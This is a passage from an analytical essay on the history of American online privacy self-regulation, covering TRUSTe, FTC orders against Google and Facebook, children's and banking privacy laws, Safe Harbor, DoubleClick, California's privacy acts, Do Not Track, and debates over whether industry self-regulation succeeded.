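Annual recertification was the main check that did not depend on a complaint. TRUSTe was supposed to review each licensee every year for changes in its policy, ownership or business model. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over its charge that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC's complaint does not include the number of reviews due, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

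The second charge concerned TRUSTe's description of itself. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called it an independent non-profit, in wording TRUSTe had written for them. Some of these policies stayed up until autumn 2013.

TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certifications again. The FTC had used its deception authority, which let it act against TRUSTe only for breaking a published promise, just as it would against a website with a false privacy policy. The FTC explained that visitors rely on seals because they cannot test a company's privacy claims themselves. Visitors had no way to test the seals either. Landesberg and Mazzarella had suggested in 1999 that the FTC might eventually examine the seal programs, fifteen years before it brought the case. The FTC (2017) later approved new rules for TRUSTe's children's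 seal, under which a company must lose the seal if it has not completed its annual review.

### Assessors under FTC orders

The FTC itself came to rely on assessors chosen and paid by the companies they assessed. In 2011 it settled charges that Google had misused Gmail users' information to launch a social network called Buzz. In 2012 it finalised an order against Facebook, which it had accused of making public information that users had been told they could keep private. Both twenty-year orders required the company to run a privacy program and to have an independent professional, approved by an FTC official, assess the program every two years.

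The assessor had to describe the company's privacy controls, explain why they suited its size and its data, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. As in an accounting audit, the assessor started from the controls the company said it had and checked whether they operated as described. An assessor could do all of this properly without examining what outsiders were doing with the data.

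Facebook's privacy controls seem to have worked as designed while users' data left the company. In 2014 a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan used a quiz app to collect information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never opened it, and passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect information about its users' friends. The Guardian reported on the transfer in December 2015. The accounting firm PwC, Facebook's assessor, still told the FTC that the company's privacy controls had operated effectively throughout the two years to February 2017. The redacted report that the FTC released did not flag the Cambridge Analytica affair.

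Google's assessments did not expose its first breach either. In 2012 the company paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated its order by placing tracking cookies on the computers of Safari users after telling them it would not. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, had found the cookies by examining what Google's code did.

The FTC's new Facebook order, announced in July 2019, required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers asserted. It also let the FTC remove the assessor. These changes probably reflect what the FTC thought earlier assessments had lacked.

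### Stricter seals and their few customers

BBBOnLine had stricter requirements than TRUSTe. A company had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its policy and practices. In Edelman's data, only 3 of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the advantage is not statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate is negative, though also not significant. BBBOnLine seems to have avoided the clear adverse selection found at TRUSTe, but these results don't prove that its seal worked.

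BBBOnLine had lapses too. In 2000, according to the World Privacy Forum, it withdrew its decision on a complaint under pressure from the company involved and issued one more favourable to that company. But the Forum still rated BBBOnLine above most, if not all, of the privacy programs of its day, partly because it published statistics on its disputes.

Few companies signed up. The FTC reported that by May 2000 TRUSTe had licensed more than 1,200 sites and BBBOnLine just over 450. The accountants' seals had even fewer members. CPA WebTrust, which sent certified accountants to audit each site every quarter, had 28 sites, and BetterWeb, a seal from the firm that later assessed Facebook, had six companies. Price does not explain why TRUSTe had more sites than BBBOnLine, since Edelman found that both charged large companies similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine.

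The difference probably came from how much work went into checking applicants. BBBOnLine's checks took time, and Edelman described a backlog of applicants. A company that could get TRUSTe's better-known badge more easily had little reason to wait, particularly if visitors could not tell a strict seal from a lax one. TRUSTe earned a fee for each company it approved and nothing for one it rejected, so raising its standards would have cost it money. Edelman also found that BBBOnLine's other seal, for general reliability, had some fifty thousand members, less scrutiny of each, and a somewhat worse record than the privacy seal.

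BBBOnLine stopped accepting applications for its privacy seal in 2007. Four years later the World Privacy Forum found that some companies, including the credit bureau Equifax, still cited the program in their privacy policies.

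## Which privacy promises became law, and why?

By 2000, American companies were promising much the same protections to everyone who used the web, but lawmakers made only some of those promises binding. Congress passed a privacy law for children in 1998 and one for bank customers in 1999. American officials agreed to enforceable terms for Europeans' data in 2000, and California passed its own laws in 2003 and 2018. Congress never passed the general online privacy law that the FTC recommended in May 2000.

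Bad conduct alone can't explain which sites Congress regulated. In the FTC's 1998 survey, children's sites were almost four times as likely as ordinary commercial sites to post something about privacy, yet Congress regulated only the children's sites.

### Children first

The Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, published a report on children's data in 1996. According to *Web of Deception*, a web page by the group's successor, CDD, the report played a key role in winning support at the FTC and in Congress for a law. The group also petitioned the FTC about a children's site called KidsCom, and FTC staff responded in 1997 with a warning about selling children's details.

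The FTC sent Congress its survey in June 1998. Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a bill on 17 July, according to ProPublica's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*. Congress added the bill to a large spending act, which Clinton signed on 21 October.

Pitofsky (1998), in *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web*, told senators that young children could not judge whether to give out their details, and that parents often had no chance to step in. One site ran a contest and posted the winners' full names, ages and home towns. Another had a pen-pal board where any visitor could read children's e-mail addresses. Pitofsky also cited an FBI investigation of online predators that had led to 201 convictions, but he conceded that little evidence linked such crimes to commercial data collection. The case for the law depended more on plausible victims than on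 documented ones, and it succeeded probably because people could easily picture those victims.

The companies were in a weak position to object because Congress was asking them to do what their own associations already recommended. The Better Business Bureaus' children's advertising unit had published guidelines in April 1997, and the Direct Marketing Association and the Online Privacy Alliance had since urged sites to notify parents and get their consent. Almost none of the children's sites in the survey got that consent.

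The U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022) requires a company that runs a site for children under 13, or knows that a visitor is under 13, to post a notice and get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. Parents can ask to see what the company holds and tell it to stop. The company also can't require more information for a game or prize than the activity reasonably needs. This last rule limits collection, a principle the FTC's staff had left out of their five, and the industry had offered adults nothing like it.

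Congress kept a place for self-regulation through a "safe harbor". An industry group can submit guidelines to the FTC, which takes public comments and must decide within 180 days. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the law. Industry programs could therefore keep checking companies, but against a standard the FTC had approved, and state attorneys general could sue over violations. Companies also got some preemption, because the federal law overrides inconsistent state laws. *First U.S. Online Privacy Law Goes Live* (Fusco, 2000) reported on 21 April 2000 that the rules took effect that day, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

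Congress passed less than the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had asked for. The FTC wanted parents of children over 12 to receive notice and a chance to remove the data, and the Senate bill at first applied some of its protections to everyone under 16. The final law left teenagers out. Pitofsky's July testimony for the FTC had also presented the children's rules as one part of a general privacy law, but Congress passed only the children's rules.

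### A bill the banks wanted

Banks had lobbied for years for permission to merge with insurers and securities firms. In June 1999, while the House was working on a bill to allow it, Minnesota's attorney general sued U.S. Bank for selling customers' account details to a telemarketing company. Supporters of privacy rules in Congress could now cite a scandal and add their rules to a bill that the banks badly wanted. Clinton signed the bill, with privacy rules included, as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act that November.

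The privacy rules in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 were modest. A bank must tell customers about its data practices and let them opt out before it shares their information with unrelated companies. It can share the information without offering that choice with its own affiliates, and with other financial companies under joint marketing agreements. Congress also outlawed "pretexting", which means getting someone's financial details by posing as them, and left states free to pass stricter rules. The Senate Banking Committee's *Financial Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2003) records a September 2002 hearing on how financial institutions were sharing and selling customers' information.

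The fourteen companies that sold information for locating people used the act as a reason to stop regulating themselves. When their group closed in September 2001, its lawyer said the act now regulated this information. The World Privacy Forum calls this explanation a fig leaf, since the members were not financial institutions and the act was almost two years old. It cites reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened by legislation or wanted to pay for an expensive program.

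The criticism is slightly unfair, because the new rules did restrict what these companies could do with data from banks and credit bureaus. The group had sued to overturn the rules and lost earlier that year. But the rules covered only part of the business, and nothing replaced the group's promises about the rest.

### Access to European data

The European Union's ban on sending personal data to countries without adequate protection threatened to cut American companies off from Europeans' data. In July 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor. A company could receive the data if it declared in writing to the US Commerce Department each year that it followed seven principles, which covered notice, choice, access, security, enforcement, the accuracy of data and its transfer to others.

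Joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, but a company that joined made a public promise, and the FTC could use its deception authority if the company broke it. Safe Harbor thus added a government list and a threat of enforcement to self-regulation, the industry's preferred method. It covered only data from Europe, so American customers of the same companies gained nothing from it. European officials had obtained stronger commitments from American companies than the FTC had obtained for Americans.

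In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001), the FTC's new chairman promised to prioritize complaints that companies had broken their Safe Harbor commitments, but the FTC did not bring its first such case until 2009. By 2015, more than 4,000 companies had joined Safe Harbor.

In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained about Facebook's data transfers after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. The court objected mainly that US government agencies could override the principles for national security and that Europeans had no legal remedy when they did. Negotiators produced a replacement in 2016, which the court struck down in 2020, and a third deal in 2023. Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026) reports that a US Supreme Court decision has raised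 questions about the third deal's future.

### DoubleClick and the advertising code

DoubleClick, the largest internet advertising network, placed ads on thousands of websites. Its cookies let it recognise the same browser on all of them, and it had told the public that the resulting profiles were anonymous. In November 1999 it completed its purchase of Abacus Direct, which held the catalogue purchases of about 90 million American households under their names and addresses. DoubleClick also rewrote its privacy policy so that it could combine the two sets of records. If someone typed their name into a form on a participating site, the company could link that name to the browser's history and to years of catalogue purchases.

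Newspapers reported the plan early in 2000. In February the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC, which opened an inquiry, and Michigan's attorney general threatened to sue. On 2 March DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said he had made a mistake by planning to merge the records before government and industry had agreed on standards, and he postponed the merger. The FTC closed its inquiry in January 2001 because it found no sign that DoubleClick had used personal information in ways its policy did not disclose. Section 5 gave the agency little power to act against a company that had changed its policy first and then backed down.

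The DoubleClick affair ended in an industry code instead of a law. The advertising networks had announced the Network Advertising Initiative at an FTC workshop in 1999, and in July 2000 the FTC voted to support its principles. A member needed a person's consent before attaching a name to browsing records it had already collected. It could attach a name to records of later browsing after giving prominent notice and a chance to opt out. The code therefore allowed much of what DoubleClick had wanted. The FTC still asked Congress for a law to cover the networks that had not joined, but Congress did not pass one.

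To refuse tracking, users had to accept an opt-out cookie, which signaled the network not to track their browser. If they deleted their cookies to protect their privacy, they also deleted the opt-out.

According to the World Privacy Forum, which traced what happened to the code once the pressure eased, the Initiative started with 12 members, a fraction of the industry, and had two by 2002. It then admitted associate members that did not have to comply fully with the standards, and by 2006 these outnumbered the regular ones. TRUSTe, which handled enforcement, was itself a member for a year. It published less and less about complaints until it stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. The principles called for audits of members, but the Forum found no evidence that anyone had conducted them.

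Membership may have collapsed because the threat of a law faded, or because of the dot-com crash, when several advertising networks merged or folded. The first explanation fits better with what happened when the FTC returned to the subject. Several companies joined or said they would in 2007, when the FTC scheduled a public meeting on targeted advertising, and in 2008 the Initiative published draft principles for public comment, which it had not done with the originals.

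### The general law that failed

Advertisers immediately opposed the FTC's May 2000 recommendation. Wally Snyder, president of the American Advertising Federation, argued that a law would stifle the privacy technology that companies were producing every week, according to Internet News' *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation*. Jerry Cerasale of the Direct Marketing Association objected that Congress was already working to protect children, financial information and medical data. The narrower laws had become an argument against a general law, and the argument was reasonable on its face because they covered the data people worried about most.

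In June 2000, a month after the recommendation, companies including IBM, Ford, AT&T and Procter & Gamble formed the Privacy Leadership Initiative to promote self-regulation. The following year it announced a campaign costing $30 million to $40 million to show consumers how to protect themselves with technology. By mid-2002 it had begun handing its work to other organisations. The World Privacy Forum again attributes this to the fading threat of regulation.

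Industry also supplied the cost estimates that Swindle had complained were missing. In May 2001 a study by the economist Robert Hahn, paid for by a technology trade association, put the cost of complying with the proposed laws at $9 billion to $36 billion. Such an estimate depends heavily on how many sites would need new software and what each would pay. But supporters of the law had little evidence to counter it, since Swindle had already criticised the FTC's forecast of lost sales in detail.

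After George W. Bush became president, Timothy Muris succeeded Pitofsky as FTC chairman in June 2001. In a speech in Cleveland on 4 October 2001, Muris announced that he would put 50% more resources into privacy but would not yet support a general online privacy law. He accepted that such a law might raise consumers' confidence and give companies one set of rules across fifty states, but he thought it "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable one, and he wanted better evidence on costs and benefits. CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) called the speech a reversal of Clinton-era policy and quoted him as saying that "we at least need a pause".

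His best evidence was the bank law. Companies had just sent customers the notices it required, and he said that "acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". This is a fair criticism of a law that relies on notices, but it applies less to the FTC's proposal, which would also have required choice, access and security.

Muris overstated the industry's progress, though it was real. He said that only 2% of sites had some form of privacy notice in 1998, and that virtually all of the most popular sites had one by 2000. But the 2% was the share of ordinary commercial sites with a comprehensive policy, and most of the busiest sites had already posted some disclosure in 1998.

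Anthony, who had voted for the 2000 recommendation, responded the same day in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001). She wrote that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself, so Muris had not made the case for abandoning the recommendation.

The speech came three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, but the attacks probably did not cause the reversal. Muris had spent four months on his plan. When senators asked him about a privacy law before his appointment, he had replied that he needed to study the issue. He also said that national security was outside the FTC's remit.

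The attacks did change the audience's priorities. Norm Willox, a LexisNexis executive, welcomed the speech and told the Associated Press that in the past "we always seemed to take security off the table". Lawmakers' concern shifted from how much businesses knew about people to whether the government knew enough, and later that month Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators easier access to records held by companies.

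The dot-com crash mattered mostly as an argument about the cost of privacy law. In 2000 the FTC's majority had presented such a law as a way to help a booming market grow. Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) reports Muris's argument that slower internet growth made it more important to know what a law would cost, since consumers would end up paying.

The change of administration can't be the whole explanation either. No general law passed in the eight months Clinton remained in office after the FTC's recommendation. In May 2002, after Muris's speech, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill by its chairman, Ernest Hollings, but the full Senate never voted on it. A general law was in difficulty before Muris arrived, and his speech ended the support of the one federal agency that had been arguing for it.

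Muris did turn one voluntary scheme into a binding rule. People who wanted to avoid telemarketing calls had to sign up to a list run by the Direct Marketing Association or ask each company to stop. He proposed a national do-not-call list in the same speech, and the FTC opened it in 2003. The list had two advantages that the online law lacked. The FTC already had the power to write telemarketing rules, and people who got unwanted calls knew who was making them.

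### California and the ballot

In 2003 California became the first state to require commercial websites to post a privacy policy. The law applied to any site that collected personal information from Californians, so it covered most of the American web. It filled the gap that the FTC had complained about since 1998. It was easy to pass, probably because most large companies already had a policy and lost little by it.

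California passed a stricter financial privacy law the same year, but only after campaigners had collected several hundred thousand signatures to put their own version before voters. Legislators acted before the initiative reached the ballot. The state could pass a stricter law only because Congress had left states free to go further than the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, used the same method in 2018. He spent more than $3 million on an initiative that would have given Californians rights over the data companies held about them, and collected over 600,000 signatures. Google, Facebook and other companies paid for a campaign against it. In March newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, and in April Facebook withdrew from the campaign.

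Mactaggart then offered to drop the initiative if legislators passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it. They passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously, and the governor signed it that day. The act lets people find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted, and refuse its sale.

Companies accepted the act because the initiative would have been worse for them. The initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation, while the act allowed private lawsuits only over data breaches. The legislature could also amend an ordinary law much more easily than an initiative, and companies had until January 2020, when the act took effect, to ask for changes.

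Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, says the government's hands-off approach ended with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. This slightly overstates the scandal's role. Mactaggart had begun his initiative the year before it broke, and without the initiative Californians would have been just as outraged but would have had no proposal to vote on.

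### Triggers that worked and triggers that failed

The table sorts the cases by what set them off. Some appear more than once, because the triggers overlap.

| Trigger | A binding rule followed | No binding rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Children's law, 1998; do-not-call list, 2003 | Children's online safety bills, still unsettled in August 2026 |
| An official finding | Children's law, 1998 | General online law, 2000; law on advertising networks, 2000 |
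| Loss of market access | Safe Harbor, 2000 | General online law, 2000 |
| A state acting first | Website policies, 2003; other states' privacy laws since 2018 | General federal law, 2018 to 2026 |
| A scandal with a ready bill | Bank rules, 1999; California's act, 2018 | None of these cases |
| A scandal without one | None of these cases | DoubleClick, 2000 |

An official finding alone did not produce a law. The FTC had stronger evidence in 2000 than in 1998, and a majority of commissioners supported a general privacy law, but Congress ignored the recommendation. A scandal alone was not enough either. DoubleClick's plan affected far more people than the Minnesota bank's sale of account details, but no bill on advertising was close to passing.

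Most of the successes had a draft text and a date or decision that companies could not easily put off. The children's bill was part of a spending act that Congress had to pass. The banks had to accept the privacy rules to get their mergers, American companies risked losing data from Europe, and Mactaggart had a deadline for withdrawing his initiative. The proposed general privacy law had no such date, and companies lost nothing by waiting. A dozen cases are too few to prove this pattern, and California's website law is an exception because it had no obvious deadline.

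Concerns about children, scandals and state laws have all prompted new privacy laws more than once, and Europe's court has reopened the question of market access twice since 2015. Congress still acts most readily on children's issues, but these no longer guarantee a law. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of children's online safety measures in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, and several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

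### Still no general federal law

California's act led many other states to pass their own privacy laws. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds that most of these laws share a structure and all exempt data that federal laws already cover. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined in 2026, bringing the total to twenty-three, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a press release from a technology trade association that wants a national law. Many companies that would once have opposed any federal privacy law now prefer one to dozens of state laws, provided it overrides them.

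That condition has done more than anything else to block a federal law, which companies wanted because of the state laws. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited what companies could collect and overridden most state laws, but it never reached a vote of the full House. The bipartisan American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have overridden even stricter state laws, such as the one in Illinois on fingerprints and other biometric data. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes a privacy lawyer who blames some of these failures on lawmakers from California and other states, who would not give up the protections they already had.

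House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. The bill would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would require companies to get consent for sensitive data. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue. At a hearing in June, Democrats objected that the bill would override stronger state laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said companies could go on collecting whatever they wanted as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy, which few people read. Some Republicans had doubts too. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolled through policies and clicked "yes" automatically.

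Congress has also considered rewriting the privacy rules for banks, as PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026) reported in August. But by September, with elections approaching, one expert whom Quinlan interviewed called the chance of a general privacy law in 2026 "vanishingly small". Congress had not passed one as of early December 2026. States are still adding to their own privacy laws. According to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, new laws take effect in Louisiana and Oklahoma on 1 January 2027. Delaware will extend its law the same day to companies that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000.

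## What did self-regulation leave behind?

Most of the state legislators who have written privacy laws since 2018 kept notice and choice, the reduced standard that industry had settled on in the 1990s, although they could have started afresh. Most of the organisations that promoted that standard no longer exist.

The old arrangement may have lasted because of lock-in, in which people build later laws, habits and products around an early standard. A simpler explanation is that Congress was deadlocked, so nothing replaced the arrangement. The choices that engineers, regulators and state lawmakers made when they had a chance to build something new can help distinguish the two explanations.

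### Standards that companies could ignore

Engineers designed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) to spare people from reading privacy policies. A company would post its policy in a standard code, and a visitor's browser would compare it with preferences the visitor had set. The first formal specification appeared in 2000, three years after P3P's sponsors showed a prototype at an FTC workshop.

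Companies wrote their own P3P codes, and nobody checked them. Internet Explorer blocked some outside companies' cookies unless they came with one of these short codes, so companies had good reason to post a code but little reason to make it accurate. The World Privacy Forum cites a 2010 study that found widespread errors and large numbers of sites whose codes misrepresented their practices. Many sites with errors carried TRUSTe's seal.

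Do Not Track was simpler because it involved no policy. The browser sent each site a signal that its user did not want to be tracked. In 2010 FTC staff wrote that such a mechanism could come through legislation or "potentially through robust, enforceable self-regulation". The World Privacy Forum's *WPF Responds to FTC's Report on Privacy* (2011) objected that self-regulation would "fail again once the pressure is off".

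Microsoft and Apple added the Do Not Track signal to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google followed in November 2012. It was harder to agree on what a company had to do when it received the signal. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, convened a working group in 2011 to decide. Two years later the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, quit the group, and the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, left at about the same time. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised "renewed momentum" and that Swire was among those who doubted it.

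By June 2018 all the major browsers could send a Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but hardly anyone acted on it. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018), which covered 207,000 websites, found that only 7% of sites' policies mentioned Do Not Track, mostly to say that the company ignored it. None of the outside trackers whose policies the audit examined offered unqualified support. California had amended its privacy-policy law in 2013 to make companies disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could comply by disclosing that they did nothing. W3C's working group explained in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* that too few companies had adopted its rules to justify going further. The group closed in January 2019.

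A signal very similar to Do Not Track has since gained legal force. The Future of Privacy Forum lists seven states, California first, that require businesses to honour opt-outs sent by a browser, mainly through a specification called the Global Privacy Control. Do Not Track's technology worked, so it probably failed because businesses didn't have to obey it. But even in these seven states, businesses can generally track people who haven't found the setting and turned it on.

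The Digital Advertising Alliance launched its own version of notice and choice in 2009, and the program is still running. Its AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle on targeted advertisements, links to an explanation and a way to opt out of targeting by participating companies. The advertising codes have done better than the seals. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) found in *Privacy Policies over Time* that references to the Network Advertising Initiative in privacy policies rose about fourfold in ten years, while references to TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau barely changed. But a reference shows only that a company mentions a program, and in 2011 the World Privacy Forum thought it was too soon to judge the revived Initiative.

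### Longer notices, few readers

Notice and choice has lasted, but it works only if people read the notices or at least use the choices, and the notices have become harder to read. Amos and colleagues used the Internet Archive to recover more than a million English-language policies from over 130,000 websites. The median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, and its reading level rose from the end of high school in 2000 to college level. About a fifth of sites also linked to at least one other company's privacy policy. According to the 2018 audit, reading a site's policy and those of its outside trackers would take more than 84 minutes on average.

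Longer policies did not close the disclosure gap that the FTC found with third-party cookies in 2000. In 2019 about 26% of policies mentioned web beacons, which are tiny, usually invisible images that report a visit to another company's server. Other researchers had found beacons on about 95% of the 10,000 busiest sites. The comparison is rough because the policies came from a wider set of sites, and Amos and colleagues point out that some companies may rely on the tracker's own policy to explain the beacons. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

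Many people also misunderstood what a privacy policy was. *Privacy Self Regulation* (Hoofnagle, 2005), a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cited a 2003 survey in which 57% of respondents believed that a company with a privacy policy would not share their information. Commissioner Leary had worried about this misunderstanding in 2000.

Consumers may have done little to protect their privacy partly because the available tools were inconvenient and limited. In a blog post replying to Hoofnagle, *EPIC Report on Privacy Self-Regulation* (2005), Eric Goldman wrote that privacy advocates had to acknowledge consumers' "general malaise" about protecting themselves, and asked what explained it. Hoofnagle's figures on telemarketing suggest part of the explanation. The Direct Marketing Association's opt-out list attracted 4.8 million people in 17 years. It covered only the association's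 members, and people had to write a letter to join it or pay to join online. The FTC's do-not-call list was free, took a phone call or a visit to a website, and covered far more callers. People registered 10 million numbers on the first day and more than 80 million by 2005. Both lists were opt-outs, so the difference lay in how easy they were to use and how much they covered. The comparison with online privacy is limited, though, because tracking is harder to notice than a phone call.

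### Deadlock or lock-in?

Deadlock explains the lack of a federal law, but not why notice and choice also spread through institutions that were free to act, starting with the FTC.

The 1998 case against GeoCities shows how the FTC helped to spread privacy notices. According to the FTC, the company had promised its two million members not to release their income, education or marital status without permission, then disclosed the information to marketers. The FTC's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998) describes the twenty-year order that settled the case. The order required a privacy notice explaining who would receive people's data and how they could see it or have it removed. The FTC drafted a sentence that GeoCities could use, beginning "NOTICE: We collect personal information on this site". Existing members over 12 could opt out of having GeoCities keep their data. Each violation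 of the final order could bring a penalty of up to $11,000. But the order did not limit what GeoCities could collect from adults, provided it told them.

Congress followed much the same model in its privacy laws for children and bank customers. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, observe that these laws relied heavily on notice and choice and mostly let companies decide what to collect.

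The state laws passed since 2021 are a better test, because by then it was well known that few people read privacy policies. Virginia's 2021 law, which many states copied, lets residents see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. It also requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis. The law limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed, so a company can justify collecting more by disclosing broader purposes. Maryland's 2024 law instead ties the limit to the product or service the customer has asked for.

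Amos and colleagues regard California's recent laws as a break from notice and choice because they guarantee people specific rights. This is partly right, since the typical website in 2000 offered no right to have data deleted. However, the FTC had already listed access among its principles in 1998, and Californians who want to use these rights usually still have to find out which companies hold their data and ask them.

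Long notices by themselves are poor evidence of lock-in, because European law produces them too. Amos and colleagues found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, prompted the most widespread changes to privacy policies in a decade. Policies that mentioned its terms grew by an average of 136 lines in the first half of that year, compared with 15 lines for other policies. The opt-out is a more distinctively American legacy. A European company needs a legal ground before it processes personal data, whereas most state laws let an American company process ordinary data until someone objects.

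Habits inside companies may have helped to preserve the model. Ari Waldman, a law professor, argues in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* that corporate routines have made individual rights and internal procedures look like the natural form of privacy law. A rival explanation is that companies prefer opt-outs because they are cheap, and would have lobbied for them whatever had happened in the 1990s. The state laws aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Companies' preferences and the early standard probably reinforced each other, since lobbyists could offer legislators a model that most large firms already followed. Lock-in is therefore a good explanation of what the state laws contain, but it does little to explain why Congress passed no comparable law.

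### What counts as failure

Rubinstein writes in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* that, according to its many critics, privacy self-regulation is simply a failure. These critics don't all mean the same thing by failure. In *Many Failures*, Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum treat the disappearance of a program as a failure in itself. They add that industry typically wrote the rules in secret, with few or no consumer representatives on the governing boards.

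Whether a program disappeared is a crude test of self-regulation. Gellman and Dixon left out TRUSTe, which survived, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, which began after the period they studied. Survival is also weak evidence that a program worked. Safe Harbor, the arrangement for European data, was still running in 2011, but three studies had found companies claiming to belong without meeting its requirements. According to the World Privacy Forum, perhaps the Commerce Department's most prominent response was a disclaimer on its website that it could not guarantee the accuracy of the information there.

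Hoofnagle judged self-regulation by what happened to people's privacy. Ten years after the first FTC workshop, he argued, notice was the only one of the FTC's principles that had become common, and tracking had got worse. In 1997 his organisation had found cookies on about a quarter of the 100 busiest sites, and most of the sites let visitors in without asking for personal details. By 2005, 13 of the 25 largest newspapers required some personal information from online readers. Judging by privacy is fairer than counting the self-regulatory organisations that closed, although new technology would have increased tracking under many kinds of law. Hoofnagle also blamed self-regulation for stalling legislation in Congress. That is plausible for laws on data brokers and advertising networks, whose codes the FTC had endorsed, but harder to show for a general privacy law, which faced other obstacles.

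Defenders of self-regulation argue first that companies did post privacy policies, which were rare on ordinary commercial sites in 1998 and almost universal on the busiest ones by 2001. Even Hoofnagle conceded that companies had begun giving notice.

Their second point is that posted promises had legal consequences that customers could not have secured on their own. Airline passengers sued in 2004 and 2005 after carriers gave their records to the government, arguing that this broke the carriers' privacy policies. They lost, mainly because they could not show damages, and one court noted that they had not claimed to have read the policy. The FTC could act without finding a customer who had lost money. According to Solove and Hartzog, the FTC brought just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, and the annual number rose from nine in 2002 to 24 in 2012.

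At first the FTC mostly charged companies with breaking specific promises. It later objected to inadequate notice, poor data security, and companies applying new privacy policies to data they already held. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, but privacy lawyers studied these so closely that Solove and Hartzog compare them to common law, the rules judges build up case by case. The comparison is a little generous to the FTC, because few judges tested its theories and its privacy division had about 45 staff. New officials can also change the agency's direction. A later head of consumer protection at the FTC told AdExchanger that the agency should focus on enforcing the privacy laws Congress has passed.

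Third, companies changed how they managed privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders. They found that the officers' concern had widened from consent procedures to whether a company was violating its customers' expectations. They later extended the research to Europe, conducting over 100 interviews. The pair told Solove that low-level managers with little influence had handled privacy in the mid-1990s, but two decades later the leading American and German firms had senior privacy officers with access to the board. They said these firms were ahead of leading firms in France, Spain and Britain, although European law was stricter on paper.

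This is the strongest evidence for the American approach, but the interviews began with the best firms and relied heavily on what privacy staff said about their own work. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman talked to engineers and to the lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Many thought privacy meant little more than giving notice, and few of the engineers remembered discussing it one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy officer. His findings were preliminary, but he also noticed that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their products. Some of the credit for good practice therefore belongs to the FTC. Even its defenders thought it needed more power, as Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove argued in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge, but Not Without Help From Congress* (2019).

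Self-regulation got most large companies to describe their data practices publicly and gave the FTC promises to enforce, but it did not restrain the practices themselves. Companies could stay out of the programs or leave them, members could collect almost any data as long as they disclosed it, and few outsiders checked whether the disclosures were true.

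## When do companies regulate themselves in earnest?

The privacy programs mostly grew while companies feared a law and shrank once the fear passed. Economists had a good explanation for this by 2000. But chemical makers have run their own program since 1989 and nuclear operators since 1979, so the explanation also has to account for self-regulation that lasts.

### Why companies volunteer

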